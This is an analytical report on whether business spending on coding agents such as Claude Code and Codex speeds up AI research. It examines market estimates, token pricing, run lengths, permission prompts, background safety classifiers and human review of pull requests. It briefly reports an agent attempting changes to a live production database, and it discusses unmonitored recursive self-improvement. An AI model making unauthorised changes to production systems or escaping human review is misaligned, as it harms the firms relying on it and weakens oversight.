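# Enterprise spending on coding agents as a driver of AI autonomy

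## The argument and the terms it uses

A coding agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Businesses and other organisations now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for such tools. Much of that money goes to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies also use coding agents heavily themselves, because AI research consists largely of writing code that trains models and runs experiments.

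That overlap has led to an argument about the pace of AI. A bank or a hospital may keep agents out of its own decisions for fear of errors, lawsuits or regulators. But if businesses are also paying for agents that write software with little supervision, they are paying for autonomous ability in the field closest to AI research, and their caution elsewhere may do little to slow AI developers. Whether this is right depends on several separate claims, and on what an agent does without supervision.

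### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that receipts show the wrong date for orders placed late in the evening. An engineer pastes the report into a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent finds and reads the code that produces receipts, infers that the shop probably stores times in one time zone and prints them in another, and plans a change. It edits the relevant line and runs the shop's automated tests, small programs that check whether the software still works correctly. Two of them fail. The agent reads the error messages, finds that the invoice page relied on the old behaviour, edits that file too and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before merging it into the shop's code.

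Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which the agent repeats as often as the task needs. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions, carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another request. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the files the agent has changed usually matter more than the closing message.

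This design makes agents use many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Developers charge for most business use by the token. The harness sends the full history at every step, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens and the hundred requests together carry about five million. Bolin notes that OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation, because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one and the servers can reuse their earlier work. Even so, an agent that reads twenty files and runs the tests four times processes far more text than a chatbot answering one question.

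Older tools left more of the loop to people. Code completion proposes the next few lines while an engineer types, usually based only on the current file, and the engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chatbot without tools can discuss the receipt bug and write a plausible fix, but it cannot run anything, so the engineer has to do the harness's job by hand, copying the code across, running the tests and pasting the errors back. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short snippets out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and in 2025–2026 agents began writing and editing code directly, sometimes entire files.

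### Three things called autonomy

In this report, autonomy means how much an agent does, and with what permissions, before a person checks or approves its work. People use the word for the length of a run, the breadth of an agent's permissions, or the absence of human review, and any one of these can change without the others changing.

The easiest aspect of autonomy to measure is how long an agent works without stopping. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner. METR, an independent evaluator, reports a different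 quantity called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of that period, was nearly five hours. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model might have needed only a fraction of that time to complete them.

Permissions determine what an agent may do without asking. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which it asks before editing files or running commands, and looser modes, in which it asks less or not at all. In Auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Current versions start in Auto mode for people working in a terminal. When Anthropic gathered its data on autonomy, the default was still to ask, and users turned this off more often as they gained experience. Newer users approved everything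 automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

Dropping permission prompts does not necessarily mean less oversight, because approving a prompt is poor evidence that anyone is paying attention. Users accept 93% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and after enough of them many people stop reading what they approve. The experienced users who drop the prompts also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. People can also review the work at the end. In the ordinary pattern that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the agent "hands back something it believes works", and the engineer is then responsible for checking it.

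An agent that works overnight in a sealed test environment, and whose pull request two engineers read line by line in the morning, has a long run, wide permissions and thorough review. An agent that takes thirty seconds to change a price on a live website, with nobody looking, has a short run and no review. The argument about AI research depends on unattended runs, which are stretches of work during which no person approves or steers the steps. These runs would let one researcher keep dozens of agents busy on experiments, and people could still check the work carefully afterwards.

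### The premises and who holds them

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Firms pay heavily for coding agents.
2. What they pay for is unattended work, and not just quicker typing.
3. The money enlarges or directs the research of the developers who sell the agents.
4. Ability at commercial coding carries over to AI research.
5. Caution about agents in other sectors therefore does not slow AI developers overall.

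No single author has published the whole argument. Different people support different parts of it, some for reasons that have little to do with customers.

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), comes closest to the first two premises. It attributes $34.0 billion of a $77.3 billion market for business AI applications to coding, and says this is because money goes where agents can act, learn a workflow and produce "results they can verify". It also says that models able to carry out "complex, multi-step tasks with limited human oversight" arrived in November 2025. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has reason to favor this account. Its phrase about limited oversight also describes what the models can do, and doesn't show that customers use them that way.

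For the third premise, Menlo calculates that every dollar spent on developing models this year is generating $1.70 of revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before listing its shares. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that reading is right, sales and research are hard to separate, because the company intends to keep its customers through research.

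The best-known statement of the fourth premise is *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It describes a leading developer, "OpenBrain", whose models code autonomously and speed up its research with each generation. Even in this scenario, the carry-over is uneven. By January 2027 the fictional model is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which means building and running experiments, but it is only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments to run. Commercial coding is much more like research engineering than like deciding which experiments to run.

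In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), several of the same people, writing as the AI Futures Project, defend a very similar conclusion. They argue that their opponents infer slow adoption from hospitals and courts, "the most conservative actors", when the most aggressive adopters will set the speed. The adopters they care about most are the AI developers themselves, who face little regulation and know how to use their own tools. They write that worries about slow adoption "lose most of their force" inside those companies.

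This defence of premise 5 does not depend on premises 1 to 3. If developers adopt their own agents because they are skilled and lightly regulated, they would do so even if no retailer had ever bought one. Enterprise spending therefore matters to the argument only if it makes the agents arrive sooner or turn out better than they otherwise would have.

### Money as fuel and money as steering

The word "or" in premise 3 joins two different theories. In the funding version, revenue pays the high cost of the chips, electricity and salaries that research needs, so less revenue would mean less research. This version doesn't depend on the product being code, because a dollar from a chatbot subscription buys the same computing power. But developers also have money from investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. A company in that position can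 pay for research for some time without revenue from customers, although investors presumably provided the money partly because the company had customers.

In the direction version of the argument, demand determines what developers build. Even a company with plenty of capital has to choose which skills to train into its models, and customers who will pay for finished software push it toward coding. This version therefore depends heavily on which product customers are buying, and the availability of investors' money doesn't count against it. Evidence that developers would have chosen code anyway would undermine it. They might have done so to automate their own research, or because automatic tests make coding unusually easy to train.

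A developer's main source of revenue may not determine what it works on. A developer that depends on consumer subscriptions could still shape its models around what corporate engineers want, and one that depends on corporate coding revenue could spend it on research that no customer asked for.

### The case that buyers favour bounded systems

There is a serious case that business demand pushes the other way, and that the market should reward restraint without anyone having to require it. A company has to answer for what its software does, so it wants systems that work reliably, stay within set limits and leave a record that an auditor can follow. It will not keep paying for an agent that damages its database. (Anthropic's log of incidents inside the company includes a case in which an agent attempted changes to a live production database.)

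Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, a shift "primarily driven by market forces". They write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause the companies' commercial outcomes. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, making the point as a seller of AI: "No one says 'we want a less safe product'".

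Narayanan and Kapoor note that social media companies are an exception. They underemphasised safety and still prospered, in part because social harms are so hard to trace to a product. Coding seems to fall between the rule and this exception. An outage at the online shop is easy to trace to the change that caused it, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

They regard approving every step as an extreme form of oversight and do not claim that buyers want it. They argue that it tends either to turn the human into "a rubber stamp" or to lose out to a less safe competitor, and the 93% acceptance rate fits their prediction fairly well. They prefer monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and access limited to what a task needs. Claude Code's background classifier is a safeguard of this kind, as are the snapshots that let a user undo Claude Code's edits. But an engineer is more likely to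 leave an agent alone for an hour if it rarely errs and cannot leave its sandbox, so a market that rewards bounded systems may also reward longer unattended runs. The preference for limits also does little to weaken the funding version of the argument, since revenue from a tightly bounded agent funds as much research as any other revenue.

This disagreement reflects a deeper one about where AI's effects come from. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so "the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant" to its impacts. The AI Futures Project quotes this passage to dispute it. Anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can accept premise 5 without finding it alarming. But in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues from both camps favour preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

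### What developers would have built otherwise

Spending on coding agents and the ability of those agents have risen together. The spending may have driven the ability, the ability may have drawn the spending, or something else may have driven both. One can distinguish these explanations by asking, for each premise, what developers would have built without this demand. The comparison keeps the investors, the rivals and the technical facts about code the same, and removes only the willingness of businesses to pay for coding agents. If the same agents would have appeared on the same dates, the spending was a by-product. If they would have appeared a year later, the spending sped them up by a year. If developers would have put their effort into consumer assistants instead, customers did set the direction.

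*AI 2027* imagines a company, OpenBrain, that "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research" because it wants to beat Chinese and American competitors. Customers play no part in that decision. Because this is a forecast, it shows what well-informed observers expected developers to do, not what they did. The AI Futures Project quotes a similar remark from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggests that the most important reason to care about advanced AI may be its use in speeding up AI research. His remark is decent evidence of motive, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have built with fewer paying customers.

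If the wish to automate research and customer demand would each have been enough to produce coding agents, the test shows that removing the customers changes nothing, even though they did pay for the work. The test measures the difference the spending made, which is the right measure for judging whether corporate restraint would slow AI down. But removing all business demand for coding agents is a far bigger change than a few cautious firms could bring about. A bank that keeps agents out of its lending decisions removes none of that demand unless its software department is equally cautious.

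## How much businesses spend on coding agents

Most people who cite a figure for this market take it from Menlo Ventures, which estimated in November 2026 that businesses were paying for AI coding applications at a rate of $34.0 billion a year, 7.7 times the 2025 level. That is 44% of what Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI applications, and 19% of the $176.8 billion a year it estimates they spend on using AI in any form. The order of magnitude is probably right, though the estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests. The argument about AI research also depends on who receives the money and which firms pay it, and the evidence on both is less complete.

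### How Menlo got to $34 billion

Menlo combined a survey with a model of the market. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business daily. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) adds that these people together oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is about 2% of Menlo's total, so most of the estimate has to come from the model, although the survey can show how buyers divide their budgets. Rojas describes the model as a bottom-up analysis, which means estimating what each seller or type of product takes in and adding up the results.

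Spending is split very unevenly across applications. Menlo gives figures for coding and chatbots, and SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) lists figures for individual departments.

| Application | Annual rate of spending, 2026 | Multiple of 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7 |
| Chatbots and general assistants | $25.0 billion | 3.0 |
| Customer success | $2.7 billion | 4.3 |
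| IT | $1.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6 |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5 |

Businesses spend more than twelve times as much on coding as on customer success, the largest department on SaaStr's list. Even if Menlo's estimate of the coding market were twice the true size, businesses would still spend far more on coding than on any department on that list.

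Menlo attributes $24.0 billion of coding spending to Claude Code and Codex, up from about $1 billion in 2025. The other $10.1 billion, 2.9 times its 2025 level, goes to the rest of the market, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, along with app builders such as Lovable. The split matters because money paid for Claude Code or Codex goes to a company that trains frontier models, while money paid to Cursor reaches such a company only if Cursor passes some of it on.

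Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if the coding market looks large. It has also invested in OpenRouter, which supplied its data on how much agents use AI models. An investor may know more about a company's sales than outsiders do, so the estimate still has some value, but Menlo's stake is a good reason to look for a second source.

Readers of the Menlo report disagree about whether its totals cover the world or only the United States. 岳 describes them as worldwide, while Rojas calls coding the largest category of business AI spending "in the country". The survey was American, but Claude Code and Codex have customers in many countries, so a total built from their revenue would be worldwide unless Menlo subtracted foreign sales.

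### What payment and purchasing records add

Ramp and Zip handle other firms' purchases, so their data don't depend on an investor's model. Ramp provides company cards and bill payment, and can see which AI vendors its clients pay. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers in Ramp's data for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In data from Zip, which sells purchasing software, AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra received 8% of spending, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*.

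Neither figure confirms the $34.0 billion. Ramp's comparison counts customers, so a firm that pays $50 a month counts the same as one that pays $5 million a year. Zip's share covers all kinds of AI, including Sierra's customer-service agents. Both sets of records support the weaker claim that many ordinary firms now pay these vendors, and that the sums are large enough to be noticeable among a purchasing department's other purchases.

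The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large firms for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. OpenAI had about 56% of the spending, and 78% of the firms used its models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic's. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, gave Anthropic 40% of business spending on direct access to models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. The two investors asked different people about somewhat different kinds of spending, so both may be reporting honestly. Still, each found its own company in the lead, which is a reason for caution about market shares taken from a single survey.

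Company accounts are harder to dispute, because a company that misstates its revenue to investors can end up in court. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for the sale of its shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, the amended filing shows $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. That figure is consistent with a coding market in the tens of billions of dollars, but the revenue breakdown only separates usage charges from subscriptions, so it doesn't show how much came from coding.

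### Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Most public figures for individual products are old, and several are outside estimates. All are run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year.

Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Its run-rate revenue had reached $1 billion by November, as Anthropic announced in December when it bought Bun, a maker of programming tools. *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm inter.capital, gives the same figure. In February 2026 Anthropic stated that the run-rate had grown to over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, and that enterprise use made up over half of the revenue. Businesses were therefore paying for Claude Code at a rate of at least $1.25 billion a year.

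Anthropic has not updated the number since. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page that tracks the product, notes that the October prospectus gives neither a newer revenue figure for Claude Code nor a count of active users. The omission is a little odd, since the prospectus runs to over 300 pages and presents Claude Code as the clearest example of autonomous AI work.

The only figure for Codex is an outside estimate. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* puts it at $1 billion in January 2026, nine months after OpenAI released the first command-line version. Sacra puts Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, at $2 billion in February. Press reports from that month, cited by Amplifying, placed Claude Code roughly half a billion dollars above Cursor, which is consistent with Sacra's figure. Neither Codex nor Cursor seems to have a later public figure of its own.

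GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has no recent public revenue figure, but Menlo's data give a rough ceiling. Menlo attributes 96% of the $34.0 billion in coding spending to companies founded around AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for established software companies. If Menlo counts Microsoft among the established companies, as it presumably does, Copilot's share can't be more than that.

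| Product | Date | Run-rate revenue | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2025 | $1 billion | Company statement |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Company statement |
| Codex | January 2026 | $1 billion | Outside estimate (Sacra) |
| Cursor | February 2026 | $2 billion | Outside estimate (Sacra), in line with press reports |
| Claude Code and Codex together | September 2026 | $24.0 billion | Outside estimate (Menlo) |
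| GitHub Copilot | 2026 | Under about $1.4 billion | Inferred from Menlo's shares |

The jump from $3.5 billion for Claude Code and Codex early in the year to $24.0 billion in September is the least certain part of this history. It would mean the two products together grew about sevenfold in seven or eight months. In February Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. If Claude Code kept its 18% share, it would have been at about $14 billion by then, and Codex would have needed roughly $10 billion to reach Menlo's $24.0 billion total. That would be ten times Sacra's January estimate for Codex. The $24.0 billion figure is therefore possible, but only if Codex grew very fast or Claude Code's share of Anthropic's sales rose.

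Growth looks even steeper in Menlo's own comparison, from $1 billion to $24.0 billion, but that comparison must start well before the end of 2025, because Claude Code alone had reached $1 billion by November. Rojas also claims that one of the two companies has "pulled far ahead" in coding, but the figures in the article don't show this because they combine the two products' revenue. Menlo's data does show Anthropic clearly ahead of OpenAI, 55% to 31%, but in spending on direct access to models.

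### Why the totals disagree

A run-rate is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a product takes in $100 million in September, its run-rate is $1.2 billion, even if it earned almost nothing before the summer. The difference between run-rate and actual annual revenue is small in a slow-growing market but large for coding agents. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) correctly describes Menlo's revenue figures as annualised rates as of September, not money already spent. Other coverage treats them as totals for the year. SaaStr wrote that enterprises "will spend $176.8 billion deploying AI in 2026", and Rojas's headline has coding spending reaching $34 billion "this year".

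By a rough calculation, businesses spent about half the $34.0 billion headline figure in the twelve months to September 2026. Menlo's growth multiple implies that spending on coding was about $4.4 billion in 2025. Suppose that was the annual rate in September 2025, and that the rate rose to $34.0 billion by September 2026. Businesses then spent about $19 billion over those twelve months if the rate rose by the same number of dollars each month, or about $14.5 billion if it rose by the same percentage. The amount spent is the relevant figure for how much research this spending has paid for so far, but the annual rate is a better guide to what it could pay for next year, provided that customers keep buying.

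Double counting also inflates totals. If a retailer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it for the use of Claude, the two companies' revenues add up to $160, although the retailer spent only $100. The sums have been large. Amplifying cites a Business Insider report in which a Cursor employee estimated that Cursor supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue before Claude Code existed. The overlap may be smaller now, since Cursor has built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of an open Chinese one. Menlo's $34.0 billion should avoid double counting because it covers only what businesses pay for coding products. Adding model developers' income from selling access to Cursor would count that money twice.

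In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, the analyst Philipp Dubach (2026) examined how much such choices matter for business AI as a whole. Dubach's estimate was $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion worldwide, counting only revenue solid enough for an audit and counting each dollar once. Adding up the sellers' run-rates gave $100 billion to $135 billion. The research firms IDC and Gartner, which define AI much more broadly, published $307 billion and $1.478 trillion. These estimates predate Menlo's latest report and cover much more than coding, so they can't be used to correct the $34.0 billion figure. They do show that two well-informed estimates can differ by a factor of two without either being wrong.

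Counts of coding products can also understate spending on coding agents, because some of that spending isn't labeled as coding. Businesses can pay by the token for access to a model through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. If a bank uses an API to build its own coding agent instead of buying Claude Code or Cursor, its spending may not appear in such a count. About $99.5 billion of Menlo's $176.8 billion lies outside the application market, and some of that presumably goes to this kind of model access.

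Anthropic's accounts don't separate spending on coding agents from other spending. Usage-based charges made up 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, but they cover legal research and customer service as well as code. Many customers pay through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their own finance departments may see only a larger cloud bill. These providers handled about 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, which cites the prospectus (华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*).

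Some spending on coding products also pays for other work. People use Claude Code to write documentation and analyse data, and OpenAI now sells Codex alongside tools for general office work. Still, the coding done through general model access probably outweighs the other work done with coding products, because so much more money goes to general access. If so, $34.0 billion is too low for the annual rate of spending on AI-written software in the autumn of 2026, although it is too high for the year's total.

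### A small group of heavy spenders

The typical business's spending has grown much more slowly than the market totals. Campus Technology reports that average AI spending among Menlo's respondents was 4.7 times the previous year's, but the median was only 2.2 times. The average was so much higher because some firms spent far more than the rest. Over the same period, the share of enterprises paying for AI rose only from 55% to 65%, so most of the growth came from firms that were already customers.

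Anthropic's revenue is concentrated in the same way. Over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, compared with about 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and roughly 250 at least $10 million. According to Sacra, the customers above $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%, or about $230 each. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, and some of the largest customers may be companies that resell Claude inside their own products, as Cursor does.

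The prospectus separates out users of the coding agent in one comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, users on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Enterprise users who did use it spent about 20 times as much. Some summaries wrongly say that business users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as other users, omitting that the figure is only for the top 5%. The comparison does not include a figure for the average Claude Code user.

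These users are individual people with accounts, not client companies. Amplifying, Wallstreetcn and Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, all give the unit as users. The customers in the $100,000 group are organisations, and one of them may have thousands of users.

At 20 times $75, or $1,500 a month, one of these heavy users costs an employer up to about $18,000 a year, and 1,000 of them cost up to about $18 million. The same number of Enterprise users without Claude Code would cost less than $900,000. Almost all of the difference comes from usage, because Enterprise seats start at $20 a month and Anthropic charges separately for tokens. A company's bill therefore depends far more on how much its engineers use their agents than on how many seats it buys.

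At $1,500 each, the top 5% of Claude Code users add $75 to the average cost per Claude Code user, which is about what the average user without Claude Code costs. The other 95% also spend something, perhaps a lot, but Anthropic has not published how much.

Few employers would have 1,000 people in this group. A company whose engineers followed the overall pattern would need 20,000 Claude Code users to have that many in the top 5%. An $18 million bill is therefore more likely to come from a very large technology company, or from a smaller one whose engineers use agents much more heavily than most. If demand for coding agents pushes AI developers toward more autonomy, companies like these account for a disproportionate share of that pressure, and a typical hospital or insurer adds little to it, whether or not it is cautious.

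## Whether the money buys unattended work

An engineer who spends $1,500 a month on a coding agent may approve every command it proposes, or may leave ten agents working overnight. Anthropic charges the same price per token in both cases, so revenue figures can't show how much of the work was unattended. But pricing does affect how AI developers want customers to use agents, and several companies have published data on how customers actually use them.

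### Why a longer run costs more

The price of resending the whole history at every step depends on the kind of token. Developers charge separately for new input, for output, and for cached input, which is text that their servers have processed recently and can reuse. *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of what coding agents cost to run, calculates the price of a task from these three quantities:

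cost = U + cC + pO

U and C are the numbers of uncached and cached input tokens, summed over all steps, and O is the number of output tokens. The factors c and p are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to an uncached input token. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives c as between 0.05 and 0.1. Cached tokens are therefore cheap, but the customer pays for them again at every later step.

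In the earlier example of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, 100,000 of the five million tokens are new and 4.95 million are cached. If c is 0.1 and we ignore the higher price of output, the run costs as much as 595,000 new tokens. A run of 200 steps costs as much as 2.19 million new tokens, so doubling the run's length multiplies the bill by 3.7.

Real sessions show the same pattern. *TraceLab* (2026) priced recorded sessions at the developers' published rates and found that rereading earlier context accounted for 59.5% of the cost and output for only 11.2%. Harnesses can trim the history to save money, but any change to it invalidates the cached copy of everything after that point.

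A seller that charges by the token therefore earns more from one long run than from two runs half as long. The seller's computing costs also rise, so the extra revenue is not all profit.

### What extra effort buys

The index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives each coding agent a score for a fixed set of software tasks, along with the average cost of a task at per-token prices. Amplifying reproduces results from June 2026, when the set had 358 tasks. (Artificial Analysis has since changed the tasks, so newer scores are not comparable.) All of these models ran in Claude Code:

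| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 77.2 | $4.62 | 4.8 million | 18 minutes |
| Opus 4.8, medium | 67.2 | $1.60 | 1.7 million | 9 minutes |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 66.6 | $4.14 | 5.7 million | 14 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5 | $0.76 | 3.7 million | 42 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 50.1 | $0.35 | 3.5 million | 18 minutes |

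With Opus 4.8, going from medium to maximum effort doubled the time, nearly tripled the cost and raised the score by ten points. If the score is roughly the percentage of tasks solved, a firm with 100 such tasks would pay $302 more to solve ten more of them, or about $30 each. An hour of most engineers' time costs more than that, so many firms would pay it, and Anthropic would get 2.9 times the revenue from the same tasks.

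The other rows show that a long run does not necessarily bring the seller much revenue. Kimi K2.6 took more than twice as long as Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and cost a sixth as much. Better models can also reduce the revenue from a given task. Opus 4.8 at medium effort slightly outscored Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for 39% of the cost, so Anthropic gains from the better model only if customers respond by giving it more tasks or harder ones.

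Competition also limits the incentive, because a developer that padded its agents' runs to sell tokens would be easy to undercut. According to Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), Cursor's own model ranked third on the index in May and cost a tenth or less as much per task as the two agents above it. On Cursor's own benchmark, as of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at $6.54 a task, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at $10.51.

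The comparison comes from a benchmark, so nobody supervised the agents at either effort setting. The setting controls how much work the model puts into a task, and a firm can pay for maximum effort and still read every line of the result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that buyers have a reason to pay for more work from the model, but not that they want less human involvement.

### Flat prices reverse the incentive

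When a customer pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra step uses the seller's computing power and brings in no extra revenue. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. At per-token prices, that would pay for about 43 tasks at $4.62 each. Anthropic limits how much a subscriber can use the plan in each five-hour session and each week.

GitHub's experience shows that flat prices suit long runs badly. GitHub (2025) announced in July that a session with its Copilot coding agent would count as one "premium request", regardless of how many files the agent changed. GitHub (2026) dropped this pricing less than a year later. It explained that it had absorbed much of the rising cost because a quick question and "a multi-hour autonomous coding session" could cost the user the same. Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged for agents by the token, while the older code completion remains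 unlimited on paid plans.

So for most of a year, GitHub promoted an agent that earned it less the longer the agent worked. Token revenue can't have been the reason, although GitHub may have hoped to raise the price later or feared losing customers to rivals. Vendors now fairly commonly have an incentive to sell longer runs to large buyers, since Anthropic's Enterprise plan also charges for usage on top of the seat fee.

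### How long agents run in practice

The median turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, which suggests that most runs are short. Anthropic also found that turn lengths at nearly every percentile below the 99th had stayed about the same for months, so the growth in the longest turns came from a very small share of use. Those turns lengthened smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already work more independently than users let them.

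Those figures include hobbyists. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from companies and finds a median session of one minute. The 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94, about twice Anthropic's figure. Companies' typical sessions are therefore about as short as everyone else's. Their longest sessions may be longer, but Jellyfish gathered its data some months later and with newer models.

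Some of the longest runs involved little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also reports that people were barely involved in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Its method makes some gap almost inevitable, because a turn ends when the user next types something. Nobody types during a 90-minute turn, but the engineer may be reading the output the whole time.

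OpenAI's employees run Codex for substantially longer each day than its customers do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex was active for each user in a day. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were its paid contractors. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The figure at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because the hours of agents running at the same time are added together. The median customer used Codex only now and then during the day. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and need no persuading to use Codex, so Johnston and colleagues treat them as a preview of what others may do later.

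Experienced users of Claude Code, as described earlier, approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The most common reason to interrupt, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests the user was still following the work.

Anthropic's second source is its API, which customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions there, such as running a command or editing a file, and almost half were in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits because Anthropic's classifier tended to overcount human involvement. At least a quarter of the actions therefore appeared to involve no person, although someone may have checked the results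 later.

### Who checks the finished work

Public code on GitHub offers some evidence on whether people check an agent's work afterwards, because anyone can see who reviewed a pull request before it was merged. Amplifying sampled merged pull requests by Claude Code in the summer of 2026 and found that 20% had a human reviewer. In repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), the share was 30.5%. The typical unreviewed change was merged after about 22 minutes and the typical reviewed one after about 33 hours. These timings come from only 120 pull requests.

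Other agents look quite different. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 merged pull requests by several agents in the better-known repositories and found that 44% had a human reviewer. People reviewed nearly all of the work by Cursor's and GitHub's agents, but less than half of the work by Codex and by Cognition's Devin. Amplifying concludes that humans still review most agent work, but its own 44% figure contradicts this.

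Academic studies give similar numbers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at repositories that receive pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by other agents, so a person reviewed about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Human-written pull requests were slightly less likely to have any recorded review, so the missing reviews partly reflect how public projects work in general.

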